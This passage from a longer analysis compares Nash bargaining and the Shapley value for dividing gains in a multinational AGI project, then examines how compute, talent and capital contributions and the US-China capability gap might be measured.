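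Many pairs of demands could be equilibria in the second stage. If the leader is sure to demand 70, the laggard can do no better than demand 30, and the same holds for most other splits. Nash narrowed these down by making the parties slightly unsure how much is available, so that a larger demand carries a greater risk of no deal. As this uncertainty disappears, the demands approach the Nash bargaining solution for whatever threats the parties have made.

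For two states dividing 100, this means that

leader's share = 50 + (leader's disagreement payoff − laggard's disagreement payoff) / 2

The split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat raises a side's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. In the example with solo values of 60 and 0, suppose the laggard could sabotage the leader's data centres, which would lower the leader's payoff to 30 and the laggard's to −10. The threat alone moves the split from 80/20 to 70/30. If instead only the leader had a threat, such as cutting off chip exports, and carrying it out would lower the leader's payoff to 56 and the laggard's to −20, the split would move to 88/12.

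Neither side carries out its threat in equilibrium, since they reach a deal, but building the means to carry it out still takes resources. The laggard would be willing to spend up to 10 on its ability to sabotage, and the leader up to 10 on defences that made the sabotage harmless. If each spent 8, the split would return to 80/20, and the two states would have wasted a total of 16. Goldstein and Salib worry that a state falling behind might attack the leader. Under Nash's 1953 rule, such a state would profit from preparing an attack even if it never intended to launch one.

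Threats can also leave one party worse off with a deal than it would be with no deal and no threats. If the laggard's sabotage would destroy the leader's program, while still reducing the laggard's own payoff by 10, the leader's share falls to 55. That is less than the 60 it could earn alone without interference. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that this can happen in general when parties choose their threats. A leader that expected this outcome might refuse to enter talks on these terms, though the laggard could still sabotage its data centres.

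The weak point of Nash's theory is its assumption that threats are binding. Once talks had failed, sabotage would only lower the laggard's own payoff by 10, so the leader might not believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. The United States and China do, over trade and chips as well as AI, so the incentive to invest in threats probably exists outside Nash's model too.

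With more than two states, groups can make threats together. In *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games*, every group of players chooses a joint threat before a rule settles the outcome. When utility is transferable, two axioms determine a unique rule, which is closely related to the Shapley value.

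## When do the two rules agree, and how far do they part as the capability gap widens?

The Shapley value and Nash bargaining give two states the same split, provided that the states can transfer gains like money and each state's disagreement payoff equals its solo value. With three or more states, the two rules usually differ because only the Shapley value depends on what smaller groups could achieve together.

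### Two states

Suppose two states have solo values a and b, and could make V together. The first state adds a if it joins first and V − b if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

(a + V − b) / 2 = a + (V − a − b) / 2

When there are two states, each one's Shapley share is its solo value plus half of the surplus, which is also its share under Nash bargaining. If a leader with a solo value of 60 and a laggard with a solo value of 0 divide 100, they get 80 and 20 under either rule.

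*On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) calls this match surprising, because the two sets of axioms are so different, but also intuitive. Two players can form only one group, so there is only one surplus to divide, and both theories split it 50-50 by symmetry.

The match depends on both provisos. If the leader could collect its 60 only by walking out of the talks, bargaining would give a 60/40 split, while the Shapley value would stay at 80/20. If one of the states is risk-averse, Nash bargaining no longer splits a fixed sum of money equally, and the simple Shapley formula doesn't apply.

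For a project between only the United States and China, such as the one Goldstein and Salib propose, the choice of rule would therefore matter much less than the solo values assigned to each country. The two governments could skip the argument over rules and argue only about those values.

### Harsanyi's joint theory

*A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963) shows that both rules are special cases of one theory. In the model, every group of players pays its members a dividend, and each player's payoff is the sum of its dividends from all its groups. The members of each group settle its dividend by Nash bargaining, and each member's fallback is what it already collects from smaller groups.

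In the narrow-gap example, each pair of states makes 20 more than its members could separately, so each member gets a dividend of 10 from each of its pairs:

| State | Solo value | Dividends from its two pairs | Fallback in three-way talks | Three-way dividend | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 | 20 | 50 | −3.3 | 46.7 |
| Laggard | 20 | 20 | 40 | −3.3 | 36.7 |
| Partner | 0 | 20 | 20 | −3.3 | 16.7 |

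The fallbacks add up to 110 but the project is worth 100, so the three states share a loss of 10. The final shares are the Shapley values. This works for any set of coalition values, because the Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains. If pairs could make no more together than their members could alone, the fallbacks would be the solo values, and the same calculation would be ordinary Nash bargaining.

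So the Shapley value is a Nash bargain with higher fallbacks. But the states couldn't all collect those fallbacks if the talks failed, which weakens this interpretation. The leader's 50 includes half the surplus from a two-state deal with the laggard and half the surplus from a two-state deal with the partner, but the leader could make only one of those deals.

Harsanyi's theory also lets groups choose threats against outsiders, and it covers gains that don't transfer like money. Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure also links the two rules, but when gains don't transfer like money, it leads to a different rule, the Maschler-Owen consistent value. So there is still no agreed answer outside the special cases.

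### The difference with three states

Harsanyi's dividends make it easy to calculate how far the two rules part. Call the three states i, j and k. Let S be the surplus of the full project, and let sᵢⱼ be the surplus of the pair i and j, meaning what they make together beyond their solo values. Then

Shapley share of i = v(i) + (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ)/2 + (S − sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ)/3

Nash share of i = v(i) + S/3

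Subtracting the second from the first leaves

difference = (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ − 2sⱼₖ) / 6

A state gets more under the Shapley value than under Nash bargaining when the two pairs it belongs to produce a lot of surplus, and less when the other two states produce a lot without it. Suppose one pair has a surplus of 6. The Shapley value gives 3 to each of its members, while Nash bargaining in effect gives 2 to each of the three states. Each member of the pair therefore gets 1 more under the Shapley value, and the outsider gets 2 less.

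The total gains don't appear in the formula. If the full project were worth 130 instead of 100 and nothing else changed, each state would get 10 more under either rule.

In the narrow-gap example, every pair has a surplus of 20, so the difference is (20 + 20 − 40)/6 = 0 for each state. The shares are identical because the surpluses are equal, not because the gap is narrow. The two rules would also agree with solo values of 80, 5 and 0 if all three pairs had equal surpluses. A small change in what one pair can make is enough to make the shares differ. If the leader and the partner could make 56 together instead of 50, each would get 1 more under the Shapley value than under Nash bargaining, and the laggard would get 2 less.

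### The value of going solo

Suppose the solo value of one of n states rises by one unit and every other coalition value stays the same. The state's Shapley share rises by only 1/n, because its solo value counts only when it joins first, which happens in 1/n of the possible orders. Its Nash bargaining share rises by (n − 1)/n, because its disagreement payoff rises by the full unit but the surplus shrinks by one unit, and the state loses 1/n of a unit from its share of that surplus.

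With two states, both figures are one half, and the gap between them grows as more states join. The increase comes out of the other members' shares: in a three-state project, each of them loses 1/6 under the Shapley value and 1/3 under Nash bargaining.

Such an increase could be real if, for example, the leader had a secret system that it would never bring into the joint project. An advantage that the leader brought into every group would go entirely to the leader under both Nash bargaining and the Shapley value.

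A treaty could make Nash bargaining less sensitive to solo values by counting only part of each one. Shan and Kang (2026), in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, study a formula that first gives each player a fixed fraction of its solo value and then divides the rest equally. With three states and a fraction of one half, an extra unit of solo value would raise a state's share by one third, just as under the Shapley value. But a strong leader would probably refuse, because it could get less than it would alone. If the solo values were 60 for the leader, 5 for the laggard and 0 for the partner, the leader would get only 52.5 of a total of 100.

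### Widening the gap

To see what happens as the leader pulls ahead, keep the full project at 100 and let the leader do more of it alone. The surplus of each pair is in brackets:

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Very wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Laggard alone | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Partner alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader and laggard | 70 (20) | 75 (10) | 92 (2) |
| Leader and partner | 50 (20) | 85 (25) | 96 (6) |
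| Laggard and partner | 40 (20) | 15 (10) | 2 (2) |
| Surplus of the full project | 50 | 35 | 10 |

At the wide gap, the partner's resources are worth much more in the leader's hands than in the laggard's. A cheap supply of electricity, for instance, would produce more if it ran a better model. The shares are:

| State | Narrow, both rules | Wide, Shapley | Wide, Nash | Very wide, Shapley | Very wide, Nash |
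|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 46.7 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Laggard | 36.7 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Partner | 16.7 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

At the wide gap, only the laggard gets less under the Shapley value than under Nash bargaining. The two pairs that include it each have a surplus of 10, while the pair without it has 25, so its Shapley share differs from its Nash share by (10 + 10 − 2 × 25)/6 = −5. The leader and the partner each get 2.5 more than under Nash bargaining. The two rules also rank the weaker states differently. Nash bargaining gives the laggard more than the partner, because each gets an equal part of the surplus on top of what it could produce alone, and only the laggard has a program of its own, whereas the Shapley value gives the partner more even though it could produce nothing alone.

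The leader prefers the Shapley value here, even though its solo value has doubled and Nash bargaining rewards solo value more, because the pair values have also changed. Between the narrow and wide gaps, the combined surplus of the leader's two pairs falls from 40 to 35, which on its own would slightly favour Nash bargaining. But the surplus that the laggard and the partner can make without the leader falls from 20 to 10, which favours the Shapley value, and the formula counts that fall twice.

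At the very wide gap, the two rules are close again in points, with a largest difference of 1.3, down from 5. They would also be close with other pair values, as long as merging never loses value. No pair can then have a larger surplus than the full project, so the difference can't exceed a third of the total surplus. That limit falls from 11.7 points at the wide gap to 3.3 at the very wide gap, because the leader can do nearly everything alone and there is little surplus left to divide.

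The laggard might not see it that way. As a fraction of the surplus, its share hardly changes between the last two examples:

| Laggard's part of the surplus | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Very wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 33% | 19% | 20% |
| Nash | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At the very wide gap, the laggard would lose two-fifths of its share if the split moved from Nash bargaining to the Shapley value. If the full project were worth $10 trillion, that loss of 1.3 percentage points would be about $133 billion.

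### Would two states do better without the third?

At the wide gap, Nash bargaining gives the laggard 16.7, which is more than the 15 it adds to what the other two could make alone. The leader and the partner get 83.3 together but could make 85 without the laggard, so they would do better to leave it out. Under the Shapley value they get 88.3 together and have no reason to exclude it.

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by itself. With three states, Nash bargaining gives any pair its members' solo values plus two-thirds of the total surplus, so its division is outside the core whenever a pair could make more than two-thirds of that surplus without the third state. At the wide gap, the leader and the partner could make 71% of it, so they would gain by leaving. At the very wide gap, they could make only 60%, so they stay, since they get 96.7 together, slightly more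 than the 96 they could make without the third state.

The Shapley division is in the core in all three examples because they are all convex. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (2026) cites a stronger result that Shapley proved in 1971. In a convex game, even the payments from a single order of joining are in the core, so the average over all orders is too. With three states, convexity requires that, for each state, the surpluses of the two pairs that include it add up to no more than the total surplus. The wide-gap example just meets this condition, since the leader's pairs have surpluses of 10 and 25 and the total is 35.

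If the leader and the partner worked even better together, the Shapley value could also fail to keep them in the project. With everything else at its wide-gap value, the two stay under Nash bargaining only if they could make no more than 83.3 alone, and under the Shapley value only if they could make no more than 90. If they could make 93, the laggard would add 7 to the project but have a Shapley share of 9, so the pair would get more by leaving. A division that suits everyone would still exist, but it would have to give the laggard between 5 and 7.

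Sometimes no such division exists. Suppose three states can make 100 together, any two can make 80, and no state can make anything alone. All pairs are alike, so both rules give each state 33.3, and any two states would rather leave with 80 than stay for 66.7. No other division would satisfy all three pairs either. Each pair needs at least 80, for a total of 240, but each state belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 200. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games*, a 2007 paper, notes that this problem can't arise with two players. If two players lose nothing by merging, some division always suits both of them.

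Theorists have repaired Nash bargaining in two main ways. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, choose the division in the core with the largest product of gains. At the wide gap, this cuts the laggard's share to the 15 it adds and splits the remaining gains equally between the other two, so the leader gets 72.5 and the partner 12.5.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, restrict what a departing pair can threaten. The pair would have to divide its own gains by the same rule, so the leader and the partner could only threaten to leave with 72.5 and 12.5. Matching either amount is enough to keep the pair in the project, since a state that would gain nothing by leaving has no reason to go. Matching the leader's amount gives the leader 72.5, the laggard 16.25 and the partner 11.25. Matching the partner's gives them 71.25, 16.25 and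 12.5. Either way, the laggard gets only 0.4 less than under ordinary Nash bargaining.

This seems too generous to the laggard. If the partner was the one that got too little, it could offer the leader slightly more than 72.5 to leave with it, and both would gain. Vohra and Ray's rule forbids that offer, but it isn't clear what would stop two governments from making it. Under either repair, the laggard still gets considerably more than its Shapley share of 11.7.

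When any two of the three states can make 80 of 100, the core is empty, so Compte and Jehiel's rule, which picks a division from the core, gives no answer. Vohra and Ray's rule still gives 40 to two of the states and 20 to the third, but it doesn't determine which state gets 20.

They find the same pattern in a model of a research race, which is closer to AGI. Three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and firms that pool their research budgets get more out of them. If the synergy is strong enough, two merged firms beat the third so often that they can expect more than two-thirds of the prize after costs. Two firms would then do better by leaving an equal three-way split, which is what both of the original rules would give identical firms. The full consortium can survive only if it pays two firms more than the third, although nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Two states with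 complementary AI programs might be in a similar position.

### Would one state do better alone?

Shan and Kang prove that the Nash bargaining formula is the only one that both (1) gives every player at least its solo value whenever the total covers all the solo values and (2) raises everyone's share by the same amount when only the full group's value rises. The Shapley value always meets the second condition but not always the first.

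When a merger loses value, a party's Shapley share can be less than it could make alone. If distrust reduced the value of the wide-gap project from 100 to 75, the laggard's Shapley share would be 3.3, less than the 5 it could make alone. Nash bargaining would give it 8.3. This advantage matters little in practice, because the leader and the partner could make 85 without the laggard and would have no reason to form the larger project.

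The Shapley value can give one player more than the whole gain. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* gives an example in which two players face a coordination cost if they carry out a joint project without a third. The third player's Shapley value is 4/3 of what all three can make together, and the other two would each have to pay in 1/6. A trusted partner that enabled two rivals to work together could have a similarly strong claim under the Shapley value. But rivals can refuse a joint project that would leave them worse off, so their estimated coalition value should be no lower than the total they could make separately.

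### How much depends on the pair values?

The match for two states, the difference formula and the sensitivity to solo value all hold whatever the pair values are. The direction of the difference does not. Suppose that at the wide gap the leader already has all the electricity and capital it needs, while the laggard can make good use of the partner's. The solo values and the total stay the same, but now the leader can make 70 with the laggard and 65 with the partner, and the laggard and the partner can make 25 together:

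| State | Shapley | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| Laggard | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Partner | 14.2 | 11.7 |

The leader now does 5 points better under Nash bargaining, and the laggard gets 40% of the surplus under the Shapley value instead of 19%. With other pair values, the laggard's share could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds. So a leader can't tell from a wider gap alone which rule to prefer. That depends on whose program benefits most from the partner's resources, and a government could easily know its own solo value without knowing that.

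The two rules also tend to differ more as more states join, because there are more possible groups larger than a single state but smaller than the full project. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) measures this by finding the mixture of the Shapley value and an equal division of the total that comes closest to Nash bargaining's formula. With two players, the closest mixture is the Shapley value alone. Equal division makes up 20% of the closest mixture with three players, 38% with four and 53% with five, and its share approaches 100% as the number of players grows.

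Nash bargaining could still give states very unequal shares in a large AGI project. Feys's measure gives equal weight to the dividend of every possible group, and in a ten-state project only 10 of the 1,023 groups are single states, so solo values hardly affect it. In a real project, solo values could matter more than everything else combined. A leader that could make 90 of the 100 alone would get at least 90 under Nash bargaining, however many other states joined.

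## Can the contributions of compute, talent and capital be measured?

To estimate coalition values for real states, governments would probably start with data on who has compute, talent and capital, the three main inputs to AI. Researchers publish fairly good estimates of these, but it is much harder to work out from them what a country would add to a particular coalition.

### What each country has

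The most useful recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026):

| Input | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Leading AI researchers in 2025, by workplace | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The same researchers, by country of first degree | 13% | 57% | 30% |
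| Private AI investment in 2025 | 83% | 4% | 13% |

Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates the compute shares from customs records and domestic production data, so China's figure includes chips it makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news article on Epoch's data, reports that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only a tenth of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. The article wrongly places Epoch at the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.

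Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Official trade records don't resolve the uncertainty because they conflict. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

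National totals also overstate the compute available for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, all American, and its median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so these developers used a little over a third of it. The estimates are rough, with Google DeepMind's ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI also used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, not for research and training.

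To measure talent, Carnegie sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. This allows comparison with earlier years, but it counts every author equally and misses people who don't publish. Other counts differ widely. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) cites data from the company Digital Science showing 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, almost 16 times Digital Science's US figure, from a dataset that leaves out China.

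The investment figures cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. American companies received $285.9 billion in 2025, Chinese companies $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. Stanford HAI warns that the figures probably understate Chinese spending, because government funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025.

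The figures also seem to record where money goes rather than where it comes from, which is a problem for a joint project. For example, the backers of Stargate, a plan for data centres across the United States, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. These data could almost entirely miss a partner that mainly contributed capital.

### From shares to contributions

Suppose the United States and China formed a joint project, and treat their percentages in the table as units of compute and talent. The United States brings 72 units of compute and 34 of talent, and China brings 10 and 41. What each country should get depends on how the inputs combine:

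| What the project's value depends on | US alone | China alone | Together | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 72 | 10 | 82 | 88% | 12% |
| Talent only | 34 | 41 | 75 | 45% | 55% |
| Matched units of compute and talent | 34 | 10 | 75 | 66% | 34% |

In the last row of the table, each unit of compute needs a unit of talent to be useful. The United States has more chips than its researchers can use, and China has more researchers than its chips can support, so China adds 41 to an American program worth 34 on its own. With only two states, the Shapley value and Nash bargaining both give the shares in the table.

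China's share therefore ranges from 12% to 55% on the same data. The last row probably overstates China's share, since it implies that more than half of American chips are idle for lack of researchers. The think tank CNAS (2026) finds instead that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute.

A contribution also depends on how much the others already have. China's 10 units would raise American compute by 14%, which is about 40 days of growth at the rate world capacity has grown since 2022 (about 3.3-fold a year). But a group of states with hardly any chips might be able to run a serious program only with those 10 units.

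The direct way to measure contributions is to run the project with every possible combination of members. Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, did this with seven databases used to rank groups of materials by band gap, an electronic property. They ran all 128 combinations ten times each. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, all seven databases scored 0.737 in the first half of the search, while the best three scored 0.851.

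Researchers split one database in two, making eight sources in total, and ran all 256 combinations. Removing any single source from the full set lowered the average score, which would have justified keeping all eight. But one source had a Shapley value of −0.067, meaning it made results worse on average. The removal test missed this because another source covered the same chemistry. Asking what an AGI project would lose if one member left could mislead governments in the same way, and they couldn't check by running the project with every combination of members.

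### Counting inputs or counting states

Even if everyone agreed on how the inputs combine, they would still have to agree on who the players are. Suppose a project is worth 100 with compute, talent and capital, and nothing if any of them is missing. The leader owns the compute and the talent, and the partner owns the capital.

If each input counts as a player, each gets a third, so the leader gets 66.7 and the partner 33.3. If each state counts as a player, both are essential, so they get 50 each. The leader would naturally prefer to count inputs, and it could go further by listing chips and electricity separately. The partner could respond by dividing its capital into two funds and pointing out that the project needs both:

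| Players | Leader | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | 50 | 50 |
| Compute, talent, capital | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Chips, electricity, talent, capital | 75 | 25 |
| Chips, electricity, talent, two capital funds | 60 | 40 |

The project is the same in every row. Nash bargaining has the same problem. If all the disagreement payoffs are zero, it divides the 100 equally among the players and gives the same figures.

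One solution is to divide the gains in two stages, first among the states and then among each state's inputs. Game theorists call this the Owen value, and Ackölf and Sparks used a version of it for nested groups of sources. In this example, it gives the states 50 each, however they list their inputs. But states can be split or merged too. If the European Union's members were all essential to a project with one outside leader, the Union would get 50 if counted as one player and 96 if counted as 27.

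Each party that could independently refuse to take part should probably count as a player, and these parties may not be states. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so the American government might not be able to commit its country's compute and talent as one package. If the cloud companies and the AI developers could each refuse, counting them separately would be more accurate but would weaken the government's claim to their combined share.

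Contributions are also hard to assign to countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies hold nine of these positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's nationality nor the location of production is enough to show that a government controls the activity. Treating all 137 elements as players would also be impractical, because calculating the Shapley value would require about 10⁴¹ coalition values.

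Researchers can also move. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. This suggests that where researchers work predicts which state's project they would join better than where they come from. Governments could change this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats other countries could make.

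Headcounts also leave out large differences between people. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. His return may have mattered more to a Chinese program than the return of several others.

### Suppliers that the project could replace

Now suppose the leader has everything it needs except capital, and either of two equal suppliers could provide all the capital. The project is worth 100 with the leader and at least one supplier, and nothing otherwise. The leader adds 100 unless it joins first, so its Shapley share is 66.7. A supplier adds 100 only if it joins second, after the leader, which happens in one of the six orders, so each supplier gets 16.7. Nash bargaining, with solo values of zero, gives each of the three states 33.3.

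More suppliers move the two rules in opposite directions:

| Equal suppliers | Leader, Shapley | Each supplier, Shapley | Leader, Nash | Each supplier, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 8.3 | 25 | 25 |

The Shapley value makes more sense here than Nash bargaining. A second supplier gives the leader an alternative, which ought to strengthen its position. Under Nash bargaining, however, the leader receives 16.7 less when a second supplier joins, so it would invite only one.

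Even the Shapley value gives the suppliers more than they would get by competing. If they competed for the leader's business, each would undercut the other until both were offering capital for almost nothing. The only division that no group could improve on gives the leader all 100. Negotiating as a bloc would raise the suppliers' combined Shapley share from 33.3 to 50.

A capital supplier's share depends on whether someone else could have provided the money. As long as the 100 is what remains after the project has repaid its investors, the share is the same whether the project needs $10 billion or $1 trillion.

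In *Coalitional Game-Theoretical Approach to Coinvestment with Application to Edge Computing*, Patanè, Kiedanski and colleagues (2022) consider service providers that want to install computing equipment at sites such as mobile phone masts, which belong to a single network owner. The owner brings in no customers or revenue and doesn't have to pay for any of the equipment. Its Shapley share is still half of the total profit, because the project can't go ahead without its sites. The service providers share the other half, however many there are.

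The scarcest AI inputs may be in countries that hardly appear in the investment data. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Dutch machines are essential for making such chips. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the 15 countries that Stanford HAI lists for private AI investment in 2025. If a project needed either country and could not replace it, that country would have a claim to a large Shapley share even if it invested no money.

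Forethought's plan for a project led by democracies instead makes each founding member's equity proportional to its investment. The United States gets 52%, a majority intended to make the plan politically feasible, while the other eight founders, including the Netherlands, get 15% between them. But the plan also says that these countries could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, which is a reason to think that some of them could demand more than the average of about 2% each.

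### Dividing credit between compute and algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. It also used the Shapley value to divide the improvement in performance between compute and algorithms, attributing 60–95% to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

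The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit between algorithms and compute because the two interact. Suppose better algorithms alone would improve a model by 10 points, more compute alone by 50, and both together by 100. The Shapley value splits the extra 40 points from combining them equally, so algorithms get credit for 30 points and compute for 70.

Later work suggests that the interaction is very large. Ho and colleagues' results imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. A state that contributed an idea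 like the transformer would therefore add far more to a group with many chips than to one with few.

These studies divide credit among inputs, which is hard to convert into credit for states. One reason is that published ideas spread. In the mid-2010s, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing developed ResNet, a method for training much deeper neural networks. 凤凰网 reports that their paper is the most cited of this century, by *Nature*'s count. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. China, the United States and Microsoft could all claim credit for ResNet, but everyone already has it, so none of them would add anything by contributing it to a joint project today.

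### Is compute replacing talent?

If AI can do AI research, a country with enough chips may need fewer researchers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

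Suppose one state has the compute and another has the researchers. Together they can make 100, and the researchers can make nothing without compute. If the compute is also useless without researchers, both rules give each state 50. If AI researchers running on that compute could make 50 unaided, the second state's share would fall to 25. If they could make 100, the second state would get nothing.

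Anthropic's figure doesn't show how far this has gone, because a model that leads 26% of the work can't necessarily produce 26% of the results without people. If research needs all of its parts, a model that led a quarter of them could still achieve very little once the staff had left. It could also make any staff who stayed more valuable, since each of them could direct more research. A better test would compare what a lab achieves with its usual staff to what it achieves with far fewer people and the same compute.

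*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's basic model, compute and researchers were good substitutes. When the model accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow with the largest models, the two became complements, so more of one was worth little without more of the other. The data end before AI led much research.

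The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still seems like a good reason not to fix shares using today's headcounts. If AI keeps taking over research, the value of a US-China project would depend more on compute and less on the number of researchers. China's share in the earlier example would then fall from 34% towards 12%. China would want a treaty to fix credit for its researchers early, while the United States would have a reason to wait.

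### What states would exaggerate, and what they would hide

Patanè and colleagues assume that everyone reports their revenues and demand truthfully. Governments would have strong reasons not to, though they could also gain a lot without lying by arguing for favorable measures. China could ask to count chips, of which it has 18%, instead of compute, of which it has 10%. It could also ask to count researchers by the country of their first degree, which would give it 57% of the total instead of 41%. The United States would prefer the other measure in each case.

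A party may gain more by misrepresenting whether a supplier can be replaced than by exaggerating how much it contributes. In the example with replaceable suppliers, a supplier gains nothing by claiming to have more capital than the project needs, but its Shapley share rises from 16.7 to 50 if it convinces the others that its rival can't deliver. The leader has the opposite incentive, since inventing a second supplier when there is only one raises its share from 50 to 66.7. These claims are much harder to check than a count of chips because they concern what would happen in projects that nobody will ever run.

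A leader could also create a real alternative. TSMC's expansion in the United States, which began operating in 2025, could make production in Taiwan easier to replace. That might improve America's bargaining position even if the project never needed the extra chips.

States would understate some contributions. China would have to admit to having smuggled chips, which may make up a third of its compute, to get credit for them. American developers have a similar problem with their algorithms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset sizes for their most resource-intensive models. A state could prove the value of a secret method by revealing it, but the others could then copy it and would no longer need that state to supply it.

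Negotiators might therefore settle for an easily checked measure, even if it is a poor guide to contributions. Forethought's plan uses money invested, and Intelsat tied its members' ownership to how much they used its satellites. Auditors could verify either one, or meter the compute each state supplied to the project's data centres. But none of these measures would account for how hard a state is to replace, so a state with a scarce input would have good reason to hold out for a separate payment.

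## What would each state get if talks failed?

A state that holds out for better terms risks getting no deal, and its payoff would then depend partly on what the other states did, since their programs would continue along with its own. In the wide-gap example, the laggard's solo value is 5. That might be right if the leader left the laggard alone. But if the leader built AGI first and used it to take the laggard's markets or disable its army, the laggard could end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI, which would make its disagreement payoff negative.

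### How far behind is China?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released the previous December.

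Later reports disagree about the trend. Mozilla put the lag at four months for models whose files anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A CNAS report that appeared in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months.

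Some reports give percentages instead, which make the gap sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Both kinds of estimate could be right, because scores bunch together on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

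The gap also depends on which skill is tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The hacking result probably matters more to a state worried about what a rival could do to it after talks failed.

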